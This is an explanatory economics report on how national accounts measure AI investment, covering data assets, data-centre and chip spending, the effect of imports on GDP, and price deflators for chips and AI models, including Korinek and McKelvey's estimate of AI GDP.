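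The law firm might also reorganise its work around the model and retrain its lawyers. The UK government lists business processes and employer-provided training among the intangible investments that national accounts leave out. Both could cost a business that adopts AI more than the software does. The firm pays for them before they bring any benefit, so its measured productivity may fall at first. An observer could then mistake heavy preparation for a sign that AI isn't working.

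Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to record. The SNA defines intellectual property products as knowledge that developers can sell or use to their own benefit because legal or other protection restricts its use. A model that is free to everyone arguably doesn't meet that definition, even if it cost $1 billion to train. If statisticians do count it, they will count it in the developer's country. A business abroad that downloads it pays nothing, so its own country records neither an import nor an investment. BEA has published research on the cost of open-source software on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a similar method could estimate the cost of making free models. A government would also need data on use to know how much its own economy had come to depend on them.

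### National estimates of data capital

No country yet has an official series for trained models, but several have experimental estimates for data. The most detailed is Santiago Calderón's for the United States, which covers data and databases that organisations make for their own use:

data investment = cost factor × sum over all occupations of (share of time spent producing data × average wage × number of employees).

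He estimates the time shares mainly from the skills employers list in online job advertisements. The share is 90 percent for data-entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators, 40 percent for data scientists and 30 percent for accountants. To avoid double counting, he reduces the share for occupations that also do research. If 40 percent of an occupation's time appears to go on data but 20 percent of its members mainly do research, the share becomes 40 × (1 − 0.2) = 32 percent. He adjusts similarly for time spent on software. The correction assumes that researchers spend as much time on data as their colleagues do, which is doubtful at an AI developer.

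By this method, American investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, or about 3 percent of GDP. The stock grew from $710 billion in 2002 to $1,966 billion in 2024, assuming it loses a third of its value each year. Counting data as investment raises average GDP growth in 2002–2024 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year. It has a larger effect on the estimated sources of growth. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner find in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* that counting data raises the contribution of IT-related capital by about a third. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* adds that measured productivity growth is slightly lower, because part of it is now attributed to capital that was previously unrecorded.

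Very little of this $875 billion can be AI training data, so it would be a mistake to add all of it to a measure of AI capital. The occupations that contribute most are in business and finance, computing, and office support, and data investment was already large long before the AI boom. Adjusted for prices, it grew by an average of 4.5 percent a year, more slowly than investment in software, and its share of private investment in intellectual property fell from about 36 to 32 percent.

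Estimates from different countries are hard to compare. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts collected early figures for the value of data assets:

| Country | Year | Value of data assets, % of GDP | Effect on that year's nominal GDP growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2017 | 3.0 | −0.012 |
| Australia | 2016 | 2.9 | +0.016 |
| Canada | 2018 | 1.9 | −0.037 |
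| India | 2019 | 1.0 | 0.000 |
| United States | 2020 | 0.8 | +0.047 |

The American figure shows how sensitive the results are to method. In Santiago Calderón's newer series, one year's depreciation of data assets alone is 2.3 to 2.64 percent of GDP, about three times the 0.8 percent in the table. Among other changes, his method now includes government and counts self-employment more fully. Canada's figure may also be out of date. Statistics Canada began working on estimates of data investment in 2019 and has since refined its assumptions, according to ISI's *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025), a conference abstract. Many other countries are less advanced. Only slightly more than half of the countries that answered the working group's survey expected to be able to produce estimates within a few years.

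The UK government's figure is far larger, at £287 billion to £303 billion in 2024, or 11–12 percent of the economy's value added, partly because it defines data investment more broadly. It includes purchased software, all research and development, mineral exploration, artistic originals such as films, and the time employees spend analysing data, all of which BEA excludes. The UK figure is a range because it uses two estimates of how much time employees spend on data work. Data investment's share of value added has risen by only about two percentage points since 2009, with a temporary increase in 2020 because other investment fell during the pandemic.

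Even if these series covered AI more closely, they would be poor at showing a sudden change. Santiago Calderón uses one fixed time share per occupation for every year, so the estimate doesn't reflect changes in how accountants or data scientists work. His cost factor is a ten-year moving average. If computing replaced so much labour that total costs jumped from twice the wage bill to four times, the factor would rise from 2 to only 2.2 in the first year and would take ten years to reach 4. This smoothing is sensible for a stable industry, but an early-warning series would need to use each year's actual spending on computing, staff and data.

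## Counting data centres and chips, and subtracting imports

Servers and the buildings that house them should be easier to count than trained models, because companies buy most of them from someone else at a known price. But the US accounts split spending on a data centre across at least four categories, and each also includes spending unrelated to AI.

### Four categories for one data centre

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, assess the public data that could help track AI investment. These categories cover most of the physical capital:

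| Category | What it captures | What else it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | The buildings, with some built-in systems | Data centres that do little or no AI work | The servers inside |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | Servers, including their AI chips | Office computers and ordinary servers | Some servers that companies assemble themselves |
| Power facilities | Power stations and grid connections for data centres | Electricity supply for everyone else | Turbines and transformers, which count as equipment |
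| Communications equipment | Switches and other networking gear | Mobile-phone and broadcasting equipment | Networking parts inside servers, which count as computers |

Construction figures give the earliest warning, because companies put up a building before they fill it, but they leave out most of the spending. Servers account for about two-thirds of the cost of the $4.5 million rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced. The boundary between building and equipment is also a matter of convention. BEA's handbook chapter *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) counts some built-in equipment, such as plumbing and heating systems, as part of the structure.

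The computer category shows the boom most clearly. In BEA's *Private fixed investment* series, as published in February 2026, spending rose from $149 billion in 2023 to $179 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put growth at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, prefers this category to the broader "information processing equipment", which also covers photocopiers and medical instruments. Researchers such as Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve treat spending above its earlier trend as AI-related, to exclude ordinary office computers.

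Networking gear is harder to isolate. The research group Epoch AI considers the communications category too broad, so it makes its own estimate from the sales of Arista, a maker of network switches. Arista had about 19 percent of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches in late 2025, which implies a market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70 percent of that, or about $25 billion, to the United States and then adds a separate estimate for another type of switch. Each step could be wrong, but even an error of several billion dollars would be small compared with spending on computers.

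Power is the hardest category to divide, because a new power station serves homes and factories as well as data centres. BEA also lists some of the machinery separately, as "engines and turbines" and "electrical transmission, distribution, and industrial apparatus", in *Table 5.5.6U. Private Fixed Investment in Equipment by Type, Chained dollars*, which the data site DBnomics republishes. An AI developer that installs its own gas turbines would add to a category that few people tracking AI look at.

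BEA has more detailed product data on equipment, but only for years ending in 2 and 7. The most recent, for 2022, predate most of the boom. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists new lines for capital transfers and food prices, but none for AI hardware.

### Servers that companies build themselves

Investment figures may leave out some servers. Large cloud companies often design their own servers and assemble them from parts, or have contractors make them. If statisticians record the parts as intermediate inputs, the finished servers aren't counted as investment.

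Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2017), in *Own-Account IT Equipment Investment*, found signs of this in an earlier boom. Cloud companies had reported rapidly rising capital expenditure since 2010, yet official investment in IT equipment was $13 billion lower in 2015 than in 2007. In BEA's tables, IT service firms used $58 billion of electronics as intermediate inputs in 2015 but produced no finished electronics for sale. Byrne and his co-authors inferred that the firms were building equipment for themselves. Counting the parts as investment turned the $13 billion fall into an $18 billion rise and made GDP in 2015 about 0.3 percent higher.

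When the parts are imported, this error can make GDP appear to fall during an investment boom. Suppose a cloud company imports $1 billion of circuit boards and turns them into servers. The accounts should add $1 billion of investment and subtract $1 billion of imports, leaving GDP unchanged. If statisticians treat the boards as an intermediate input, they leave out the investment but still subtract the imports, so measured GDP is $1 billion too low.

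Carpinelli and colleagues still listed misclassified servers as a possible source of error in January 2026. Misclassification probably doesn't hide much of the present boom, because Epoch AI found that growth in the computer category since mid-2023 closely matches growth in US net imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

### Company capital expenditure as a substitute

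Many analysts look instead at capital expenditure (capex), which listed companies report every quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues count $245 billion of capex by large technology companies in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Company reports have the great advantage of naming the buyer, which the national accounts don't, but they are a poor measure of how much AI capital a country has.

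Part of the spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon, usually the largest spender, also builds warehouses. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, before depreciation. Capex also includes land and existing buildings. Google's capex jumped in 2010 when it bought a Manhattan office building for $1.9 billion. In the national accounts, land isn't a fixed asset because nobody produced it, and a building sold by one company to another adds almost nothing to the country's total investment.

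Companies also report capex as a worldwide total. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the largest cloud companies' spending is in the United States, while Microsoft promised only to spend "more than half" of its $80 billion for the 2025 financial year there.

Leasing causes an error in the other direction, because when a cloud company leases a data centre instead of building one, the cost may not appear in its capex. Soto and colleagues warn that capex could increasingly understate AI investment as the largest companies lease more of their capacity.

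Suppose a company reports $100 billion of capex. Subtracting $25 billion for warehouses and land leaves $75 billion, of which 70 percent, or $52.5 billion, is in the United States. If the company also leases American data centres that cost their owners $20 billion, it has $72.5 billion of new AI capital to use in the United States. The following year, it could report the same capex and have much more or much less new AI capital there.

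### What imports do to GDP and to the capital stock

Most AI chips in American data centres are imported, so building a data centre raises GDP by less than it raises the capital stock. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre in the United States, spending $6 billion on imported chips and $4 billion on American construction and equipment. Investment and the capital stock each rise by $10 billion, but GDP rises by only $4 billion because the $6 billion of imports is subtracted.

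Statisticians subtract the $6 billion because they have already counted the chips as investment, so buying them abroad leaves GDP unchanged. The subtraction is easy to misread as damage. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), cited a calculation by the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. The calculation leaves out the matching investment, which would have disappeared without the imports.

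Imports and the matching investment can also be recorded in different quarters. Kommersant links the surge in imports to tariffs due to take effect on 4 December. Equipment that companies import early to avoid the tariffs may sit in a distributor's inventory for months before a data-centre owner buys it and it counts as fixed investment.

GDP *growth* is even further removed from the accumulation of capital, because it depends on how spending changes from one year to the next. If the company keeps building, and depreciation is left aside, the figures might be as follows:

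| $ billion | Investment | Imported chips | Added to GDP | Change from previous year | Capital stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | +4 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Year 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 | −1 | 35 |

In year 2 AI investment contributes nothing to GDP growth, even though the capital stock doubles. In year 3 the company installs 50 percent more than in year 2, but the contribution is negative because more of the spending goes abroad. Investment before subtracting imports therefore tracks the build-up of AI capital much better than GDP does.

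GDP growth can also overstate how much AI capital a country is gaining, because making chips for export adds to GDP but not to the country's own AI capital. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) found in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that earlier American technology booms raised output in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. A growth surge in Taiwan could thus indicate how much capital American companies are installing.

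### How much of the hardware is foreign

Estimates of the import share vary with what researchers do about exports. Fiori and colleagues define two versions for high-tech equipment:

gross import share = imports ÷ domestic investment

net import share = (imports − exports) ÷ domestic investment.

By 2025 the gross share was almost 100 percent and the net share about 60 percent, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data* (2026). The gap is so wide partly because the same chip can cross the border more than once. Suppose an American company imports a chip for $40,000 and sends it to Mexico, and it returns inside a $50,000 server. Imports are $90,000, exports are $40,000 and investment is $50,000, so the gross share is an absurd 180 percent and the net share is 100 percent. But subtracting all exports can remove too much, since some are American-made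 machines that were never going to an American data centre.

Data centres also need imported equipment other than computers. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve found that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023 (reported in Axios, *The AI boom's hidden cost*, 2026). Only about half of these goods were computing hardware, and the rest included electrical, networking and cooling equipment. An estimate that subtracts only computer imports will therefore overstate how much of the boom came from American producers.

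Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) identifies an error in the opposite direction. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, does its design work in the United States but has the chips made abroad and sells most of them there. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it to an American data centre for $50,000. Statisticians subtract the full $50,000 as an import. They should also record $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but customs forms don't capture the sale because the chip hasn't crossed the US border yet.

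In the same proportions, $3.6 billion of the $6 billion of chips in the hypothetical data centre would be American value added. The project would raise true domestic production by $7.6 billion, not $4 billion. GDP measured by income includes Nvidia's profits and wages, so the gap affects only the spending measure, which is the one most people quote.

Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2026. It uses Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing exports, since nobody collects data on the sales. That income comes from chips for data centres worldwide, so the 0.3 points can't be added to an estimate of what American data centres contribute. Goldman Sachs analysts, starting from company revenue, had also concluded that official figures were too low. They estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the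 US economy since 2022, of which measured GDP included only $45 billion (Fortune, 2025).

### Estimates of the contribution to growth

Early estimates did not subtract imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was about 4 percent of GDP (reported in Fortune, 2025). Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from the same broad category and found that it contributed an average of around 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025.

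Shares of GDP growth like these are unstable because they also depend on the rest of the economy. In the first quarter of 2025, GDP fell by 0.6 percent at an annual rate, so a share of growth had no sensible meaning. Comparing contributions in percentage points is safer.

Soto and colleagues add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers. For each one,

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × annualised real growth.

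If computers were 1 percent of GDP and investment in them grew by 9 percent in a quarter, or about 36 percent annualised, they would contribute 0.36 percentage points to annualised GDP growth. Soto and colleagues then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The trade data don't separate servers from household laptops, so the researchers count only a fraction of those imports, equal to capital goods' share of capital and consumer goods combined. Consumer goods include clothes and toys, so the fraction is probably too low for computers and the import correction too small.

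In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared computer and software investment with imports of computers and semiconductors for the third quarter of 2026. He found that the two were about equal, so the net contribution was close to zero in a quarter when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent.

The table gives contributions to annualised growth in percentage points. The figures for Soto and colleagues' method come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

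| Estimate | Quarter | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | More than 1 | Almost 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q2 2025 | Not given | 0.6 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q3 2025 | Not given | 0.2 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | About 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Chinn | Q3 2026 | About the same size as imports | About 0 |

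Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Chinn leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, and subtracts all semiconductor imports, including chips for cars and household appliances. Both choices make his estimate lower than Soto and colleagues' method would. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) also counts research and development, which none of these estimates include.

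The figures also vary widely from quarter to quarter, even when the method stays the same. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Soto and colleagues' net estimate rose from 0.14 to 0.73 percentage points of a total growth rate of 2.1 percent. More than a quarter of that increase arose because less was subtracted for imports. An official who used the net figure as a warning would have seen almost no sign of AI investment in late 2025, when companies were spending heavily on AI hardware.

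Carpinelli and colleagues got a higher figure when they measured the value added by technology industries instead of spending on technology. These industries contributed about 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. Value added includes what companies earn by running data centres and selling services, whereas investment covers only the cost of building the data centres. But value added also includes the great deal of work these industries do that is unrelated to AI.

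Furman's later paper, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), instead used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how large GDP would have been without the data-centre boom. He put total spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Roughly half of this, 1.3 percent of GDP, was above the 2015–2022 trend. He assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction.

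In Furman's simulation, the boom had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. That effect built up from mid-2024, so it amounts to only a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year and isn't comparable with the 0.73 points for a single quarter. The simulation leaves out software and any productivity gains from using AI, but it includes reactions that simple accounting ignores. People who earn more from the boom spend more, but the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates, which reduces investment elsewhere. Adding the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom doubles the effect to about 0.6 percent.

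AI investment seems to have displaced some other investment. Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Higher interest rates may explain only part of the fall, but whatever the cause, a government that watched only total investment would underestimate how fast companies were accumulating AI capital.

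## Turning spending into quantities when prices and quality change fast

American companies spent 1.8 times as much on computers and related equipment in 2025 as in 2023. To find out how much more computing they got for the money, statisticians use a deflator:

growth in quantity = growth in spending ÷ growth in price,

where each term is a multiple of its earlier level. If the price of a given amount of computing halved, companies bought 3.6 times as much. Any error in the deflator carries over in full to real investment and the real capital stock, and official price indexes for computer chips have been badly wrong before.

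### Separating price from quality

A producer price index should measure only "pure" price change (Sawyer and So, 2018, *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*). If a chip costs more because it is faster, the extra cost counts as more quantity, not a higher price.

The simplest way to measure price change is the matched-model method, which compares the price of exactly the same product in two periods. It works as long as competition forces down the prices of old models when better ones arrive. Suppose a chip costs $300 and a new one does twice the work for the same money. If the maker cuts the old chip to $150, the price index falls by half, which is correct. If the maker leaves the old chip at $300 and lets its sales dwindle, the index doesn't move, although buyers now get twice as much for each dollar.

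Hedonic methods avoid this problem by estimating how price depends on a product's characteristics, such as speed and memory. Statisticians can then estimate what the new chip would have cost last year, even though nobody sold it then. If that estimate is $600 and the chip now sells for $300, the price has fallen by half.

The difference became important when Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors, largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 20 percent of those introduced after 2009. Nobody outside Intel knows whether customers paid the list prices or negotiated discounts. Between 2009 and 2013, the official matched-model index fell by only 6 percent a year, while the paper's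 hedonic index fell by 42 percent a year. Over those four years, the processing power a dollar could buy grew about 1.3 times according to the official index and nearly nine times according to the hedonic index.

A hedonic index can also be inaccurate if it uses the wrong measure of quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical characteristics, including clock speed, the price declines in their index slowed sharply after 2004, much as they did in the official one. Clock speeds had stopped rising because chips were overheating, but Intel was improving performance in other ways, such as putting several processors on one chip. Scores on standard computing tasks kept rising by 29 percent a year.

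The error had little effect on real GDP, because most chips are intermediate inputs and American chip exports and imports were roughly equal. An equally large error in the price of finished servers would matter more for tracking AI, because servers count as investment.

### What official indexes do now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the producer price index, has since adopted hedonic methods for microprocessors. In early 2018 it planned to re-estimate its model for desktop chips every quarter (BLS, 2018). It began adjusting server chips with the data for July 2018 (BLS, *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*) and added a correction for bias in January 2024 (BLS, *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*). The adjustment is still difficult because, as Adams and Sawyer (2024) find in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static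 Pricing*, microprocessor prices change mostly when one product replaces another, which is also when quality changes.

These improvements are of limited use for AI because they apply to desktop, notebook and server microprocessors, whereas most AI work runs on GPUs. The producer price index also covers only American producers, and most AI chips in American data centres are imported.

Consumer prices for whole computers show roughly how fast official quality-adjusted prices usually fall. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the price of a computer with fixed characteristics fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, or about 10 percent a year, although few people in 2018 would still have wanted the 2005 machine.

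Software deflators are cruder. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) describes BEA's index as a combination of input costs and matched models. An input-cost index tracks the cost of making software, mainly programmers' pay. If pay rises by 4 percent and AI helps the same team write twice as much useful software, the index rises by 4 percent and does not reflect the doubled output. Sellers can also add AI to an existing program without changing its price, and Brookings warns that software deflators are often too coarse or slow-moving to register the improvement. Bontadini and colleagues suggest comparing the price of Microsoft 365 with and without its AI assistant, Copilot, but acknowledge that this would miss improvements in Copilot itself.

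For cloud services, international guidance recommends tracking the bill of a representative heavy user. Such an index can follow the price of an hour of computing or a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but it doesn't measure whether the models' answers have become more useful.

Applying the matched-model method directly to AI models would repeat the Intel problem. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. Most closed-source models, which only their developers and licensed partners can run, never changed price after launch. Their successors often started at about the same price, even when they were much better.

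Standard hedonic methods don't suit AI well either, because they need a stable list of measurable characteristics. Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI often advances through abrupt changes in design and scale, so statisticians should price the whole deployed model by what it can do. No official index does this yet. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), BEA economists Highfill and Samuels say it is crucial to develop constant-quality deflators for AI spending.

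### From electricity to AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), the working paper behind PIIE's $250 billion estimate, attempts to fill the gap. It starts with the electricity that American AI data centres use. It then estimates how many hours the chips ran, based on the power each type draws and the mix of chips installed, and multiplies those hours by the rental price of each type.

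For example, suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.25 kilowatts. A data centre using 1,000 kilowatts all year then runs 800 chips for 8,760 hours each, or about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $14 million of computing. For the whole country, the method gives these results:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, $ billion | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
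| Computing capacity, millions of H100 equivalents | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
| Spending per H100 equivalent, $ | 33,900 | 26,500 | 20,500 |

The unit of measurement is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The last row, derived from the other two, shows that raw computing became about 22 percent cheaper each year as newer chips came into use.

"Spending" here is an imputed rent, not a total of actual bills. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract rate they could find for each type of chip and hold it constant over time. If rents for older chips actually fell, they have overstated spending growth. They checked their estimates against worldwide chip sales, which show AI computing spending growing by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. The American figures are 145 and 142 percent. They consider the two sources consistent after allowing for the difference in geography.

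Next, they assume that half of all computing goes to inference and half to training and other research, because hardly any data exist on the real split. They adjust each half for quality separately.

For inference, they use OpenRouter prices collected by Demirer and colleagues. They sort models into tiers by benchmark score, find the cheapest model in each tier and combine the price changes into a Fisher index. This kind of index takes the geometric mean of two averages, one weighted by spending in the earlier period and the other by spending in the later one. The price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens from a model of the same ability. But models were also using 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer benchmark questions. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16, a price fall of 94 percent a year. In 2025,

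growth in inference output = 2.42 (spending) × 16 (output per dollar) ≈ 39.

For training, they start from computing capacity, which grew 3.14-fold in 2025. They add an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by about two-thirds a year, a gain of nearly threefold:

growth in training output = 3.14 × 2.83 ≈ 8.9.

The two multiples, 38.5 and 8.9 before rounding, average 23.7. AI production therefore grew by 2,271 percent in 2025, after growing by 2,290 percent in 2024.

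This figure depends considerably on the assumed split. Growth would be about 1,700 percent if inference took 30 percent of computing, and about 2,900 percent if it took 70 percent. The type of average also matters, because inference and training grow at such different rates. With equal spending on each, a Fisher index would show output growing by 1,750 percent.

### How AI GDP reaches $31 trillion

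Korinek and McKelvey go on to calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine all data centres and AI research laboratories on an island that imports electricity and labour from the human economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025, in billions of dollars:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
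| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 250.7 |

The largest item is the estimated cost of inference computing multiplied by 1.5, a markup based on data about AI companies' profit margins, rather than a measure of companies' sales. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at about $72 billion in 2025, less than half the table's figure for the United States alone. Free use explains some of the gap, since answering customers who don't pay still uses computing. But a statistical office would need to reconcile the two figures before publishing either as the size of the AI sector.

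Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real AI GDP, measured in 2023 dollars, grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is approximately what that year's AI output would have cost at 2023 prices. Almost nobody would have bought it at those prices, so comparing the figure with the US economy, which is roughly the same size, is meaningless.

The level of real AI GDP is arbitrary because it depends on the base year. In 2025 dollars, the same index puts AI GDP at $251 billion in 2025 and about $0.34 billion in 2023. Growth is still about 744-fold over two years, but the sector now looks tiny in 2023 instead of enormous in 2025. A government can use such an index to track growth, but it should calculate AI's share of the economy from nominal figures rather than divide real AI GDP by real GDP.

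Real GDP could still be missing some of the improvement. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that counting it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. This assumes that every gain in AI quality passed straight through to final products. An insurer's AI subscription may buy 16 times as much capability as a year earlier, but its customers' insurance doesn't improve by as much. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the true effect is uncertain and don't claim that AI currently distorts headline GDP much.

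### Whether better scores mean more value

The 94 percent price fall is meaningful only if benchmark scores reflect what AI is worth to its users. Conversable Economist objects that hedonic adjustment tracks the quality of what companies produce, while GDP also depends on how much buyers value it. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point, but little beyond it. For example, a law firm whose model already summarises leases reliably gains almost nothing from one that can also solve research problems in mathematics.

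Buyers' behaviour partly supports this objection. Fortune (2026) reported in September that companies were setting defaults to steer employees from the most advanced models to cheaper, mid-tier ones. Demirer and colleagues matched tokens used on OpenRouter in December 2025 to models' scores on an index. About 90 percent of the tokens they could match came from models scoring 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. They also caution that a gain from 20 to 21 points on such an index may not be worth the same as a gain from 60 to 61.

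A separate problem is that an index based on the cheapest model in each tier includes savings that most customers don't take. Models with the same score can differ in price by a factor of up to 100, and open-source models cost nearly 90 percent less than closed-source ones of similar measured ability. Yet open-source models supplied only about a quarter of tokens on OpenRouter at the end of 2025, and Fortune reports that just 3.6 percent of businesses using the payments company Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. Perhaps the scores don't measure something that buyers care about, such as reliability or privacy. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price that users paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025 because they moved to better models.

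Korinek and McKelvey also have to assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed the same, because they measure spending by the cost of computing but deflate it with selling prices. Suppose a company spends $1 on computing for each answer and charges $2. A year later, competition forces the price down to $1. The company uses the same computing to produce the same number of answers, but the deflator has halved, so measured output doubles. They cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, which is consistent with stable margins, though they admit they can't observe margins well.

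Some errors work in the opposite direction. The inference deflator includes a new tier only from the month after its first model appears, so it misses the benefit of gaining an ability that buyers couldn't get before. Government statisticians once made a similar mistake by leaving mobile phones out of the American consumer price index for telecommunications. Korinek and McKelvey cite a study which found that this omission biased the index upwards by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

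*Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of the working paper, recommends reading the growth figures as a signal of productive capacity, not of growth in GDP or welfare, and proposes publishing them with sensitivity bands. Comparing the available deflators shows how wide those bands would have to be.

### The same spending under milder deflators

Researchers agree that quality-adjusted AI prices are falling, and the OECD's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Markets* finds the same. Estimates of how fast they are falling differ enormously.

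*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that newer models use. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models with the best combinations of price and performance. Among all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because they were larger and did more reasoning.

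In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Bontadini and colleagues find that the launch prices of leading models fell 24.5 percent a year per token, or 38.5 percent a year when the price is divided by a composite score of AI capability.

The table applies each estimate to the same growth in spending on inference, 2.42-fold in 2025.

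| Deflator | Price change per year | Growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, price per token | −24.5% | 3.2-fold |
| Du, mid-tier models | −36% | 3.8-fold |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | −38.5% | 3.9-fold |
| Du, economy models | −47% | 4.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slower estimate | −80% | 12-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, faster estimate | −90% | 24-fold |
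| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | 39-fold |

Using the capability-adjusted index from Bontadini and colleagues, with no change to the training estimate, lowers estimated growth in total AI production in 2025 from the headline 2,271 percent to about 540 percent. Also removing the adjustment for better training algorithms lowers it to about 250 percent, which is about a ninth of the headline rate but still extraordinary growth for any industry.

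The milder estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Bontadini and colleagues base their trend on only 19 observations, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 14 percent a year to one of 56 percent. Their quality adjustment also depends on an arbitrary scale. When one model scores about 130 and a later one 150, they treat the difference as a 15 percent improvement in quality. If the score's designers had set every value 100 points lower, the same models would score 30 and 50, and the improvement would be 67 percent.

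For an early warning, a change in the growth rate is more informative than its level, provided the method stays the same. Korinek and McKelvey's index can't show a change in the pace of AI progress because it uses a single trend for each deflator. Dividing their growth in inference output by their growth in spending gives a factor of 15.9 in both 2024 and 2025, and the gain from better training algorithms is 2.83 in both years. A warning system would need deflators that statisticians re-estimate every quarter from new prices and test results, even though the estimates would be noisier.

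It would also be sensible to publish nominal spending and raw computing capacity next to any quality-adjusted figure. Neither depends on benchmark scores. By the working paper's estimates, spending grew 2.4-fold and capacity 3.1-fold in 2025. Both measures leave out better algorithms, but they would let an official see at once how much of a reported surge came from new hardware and how much from the deflator.

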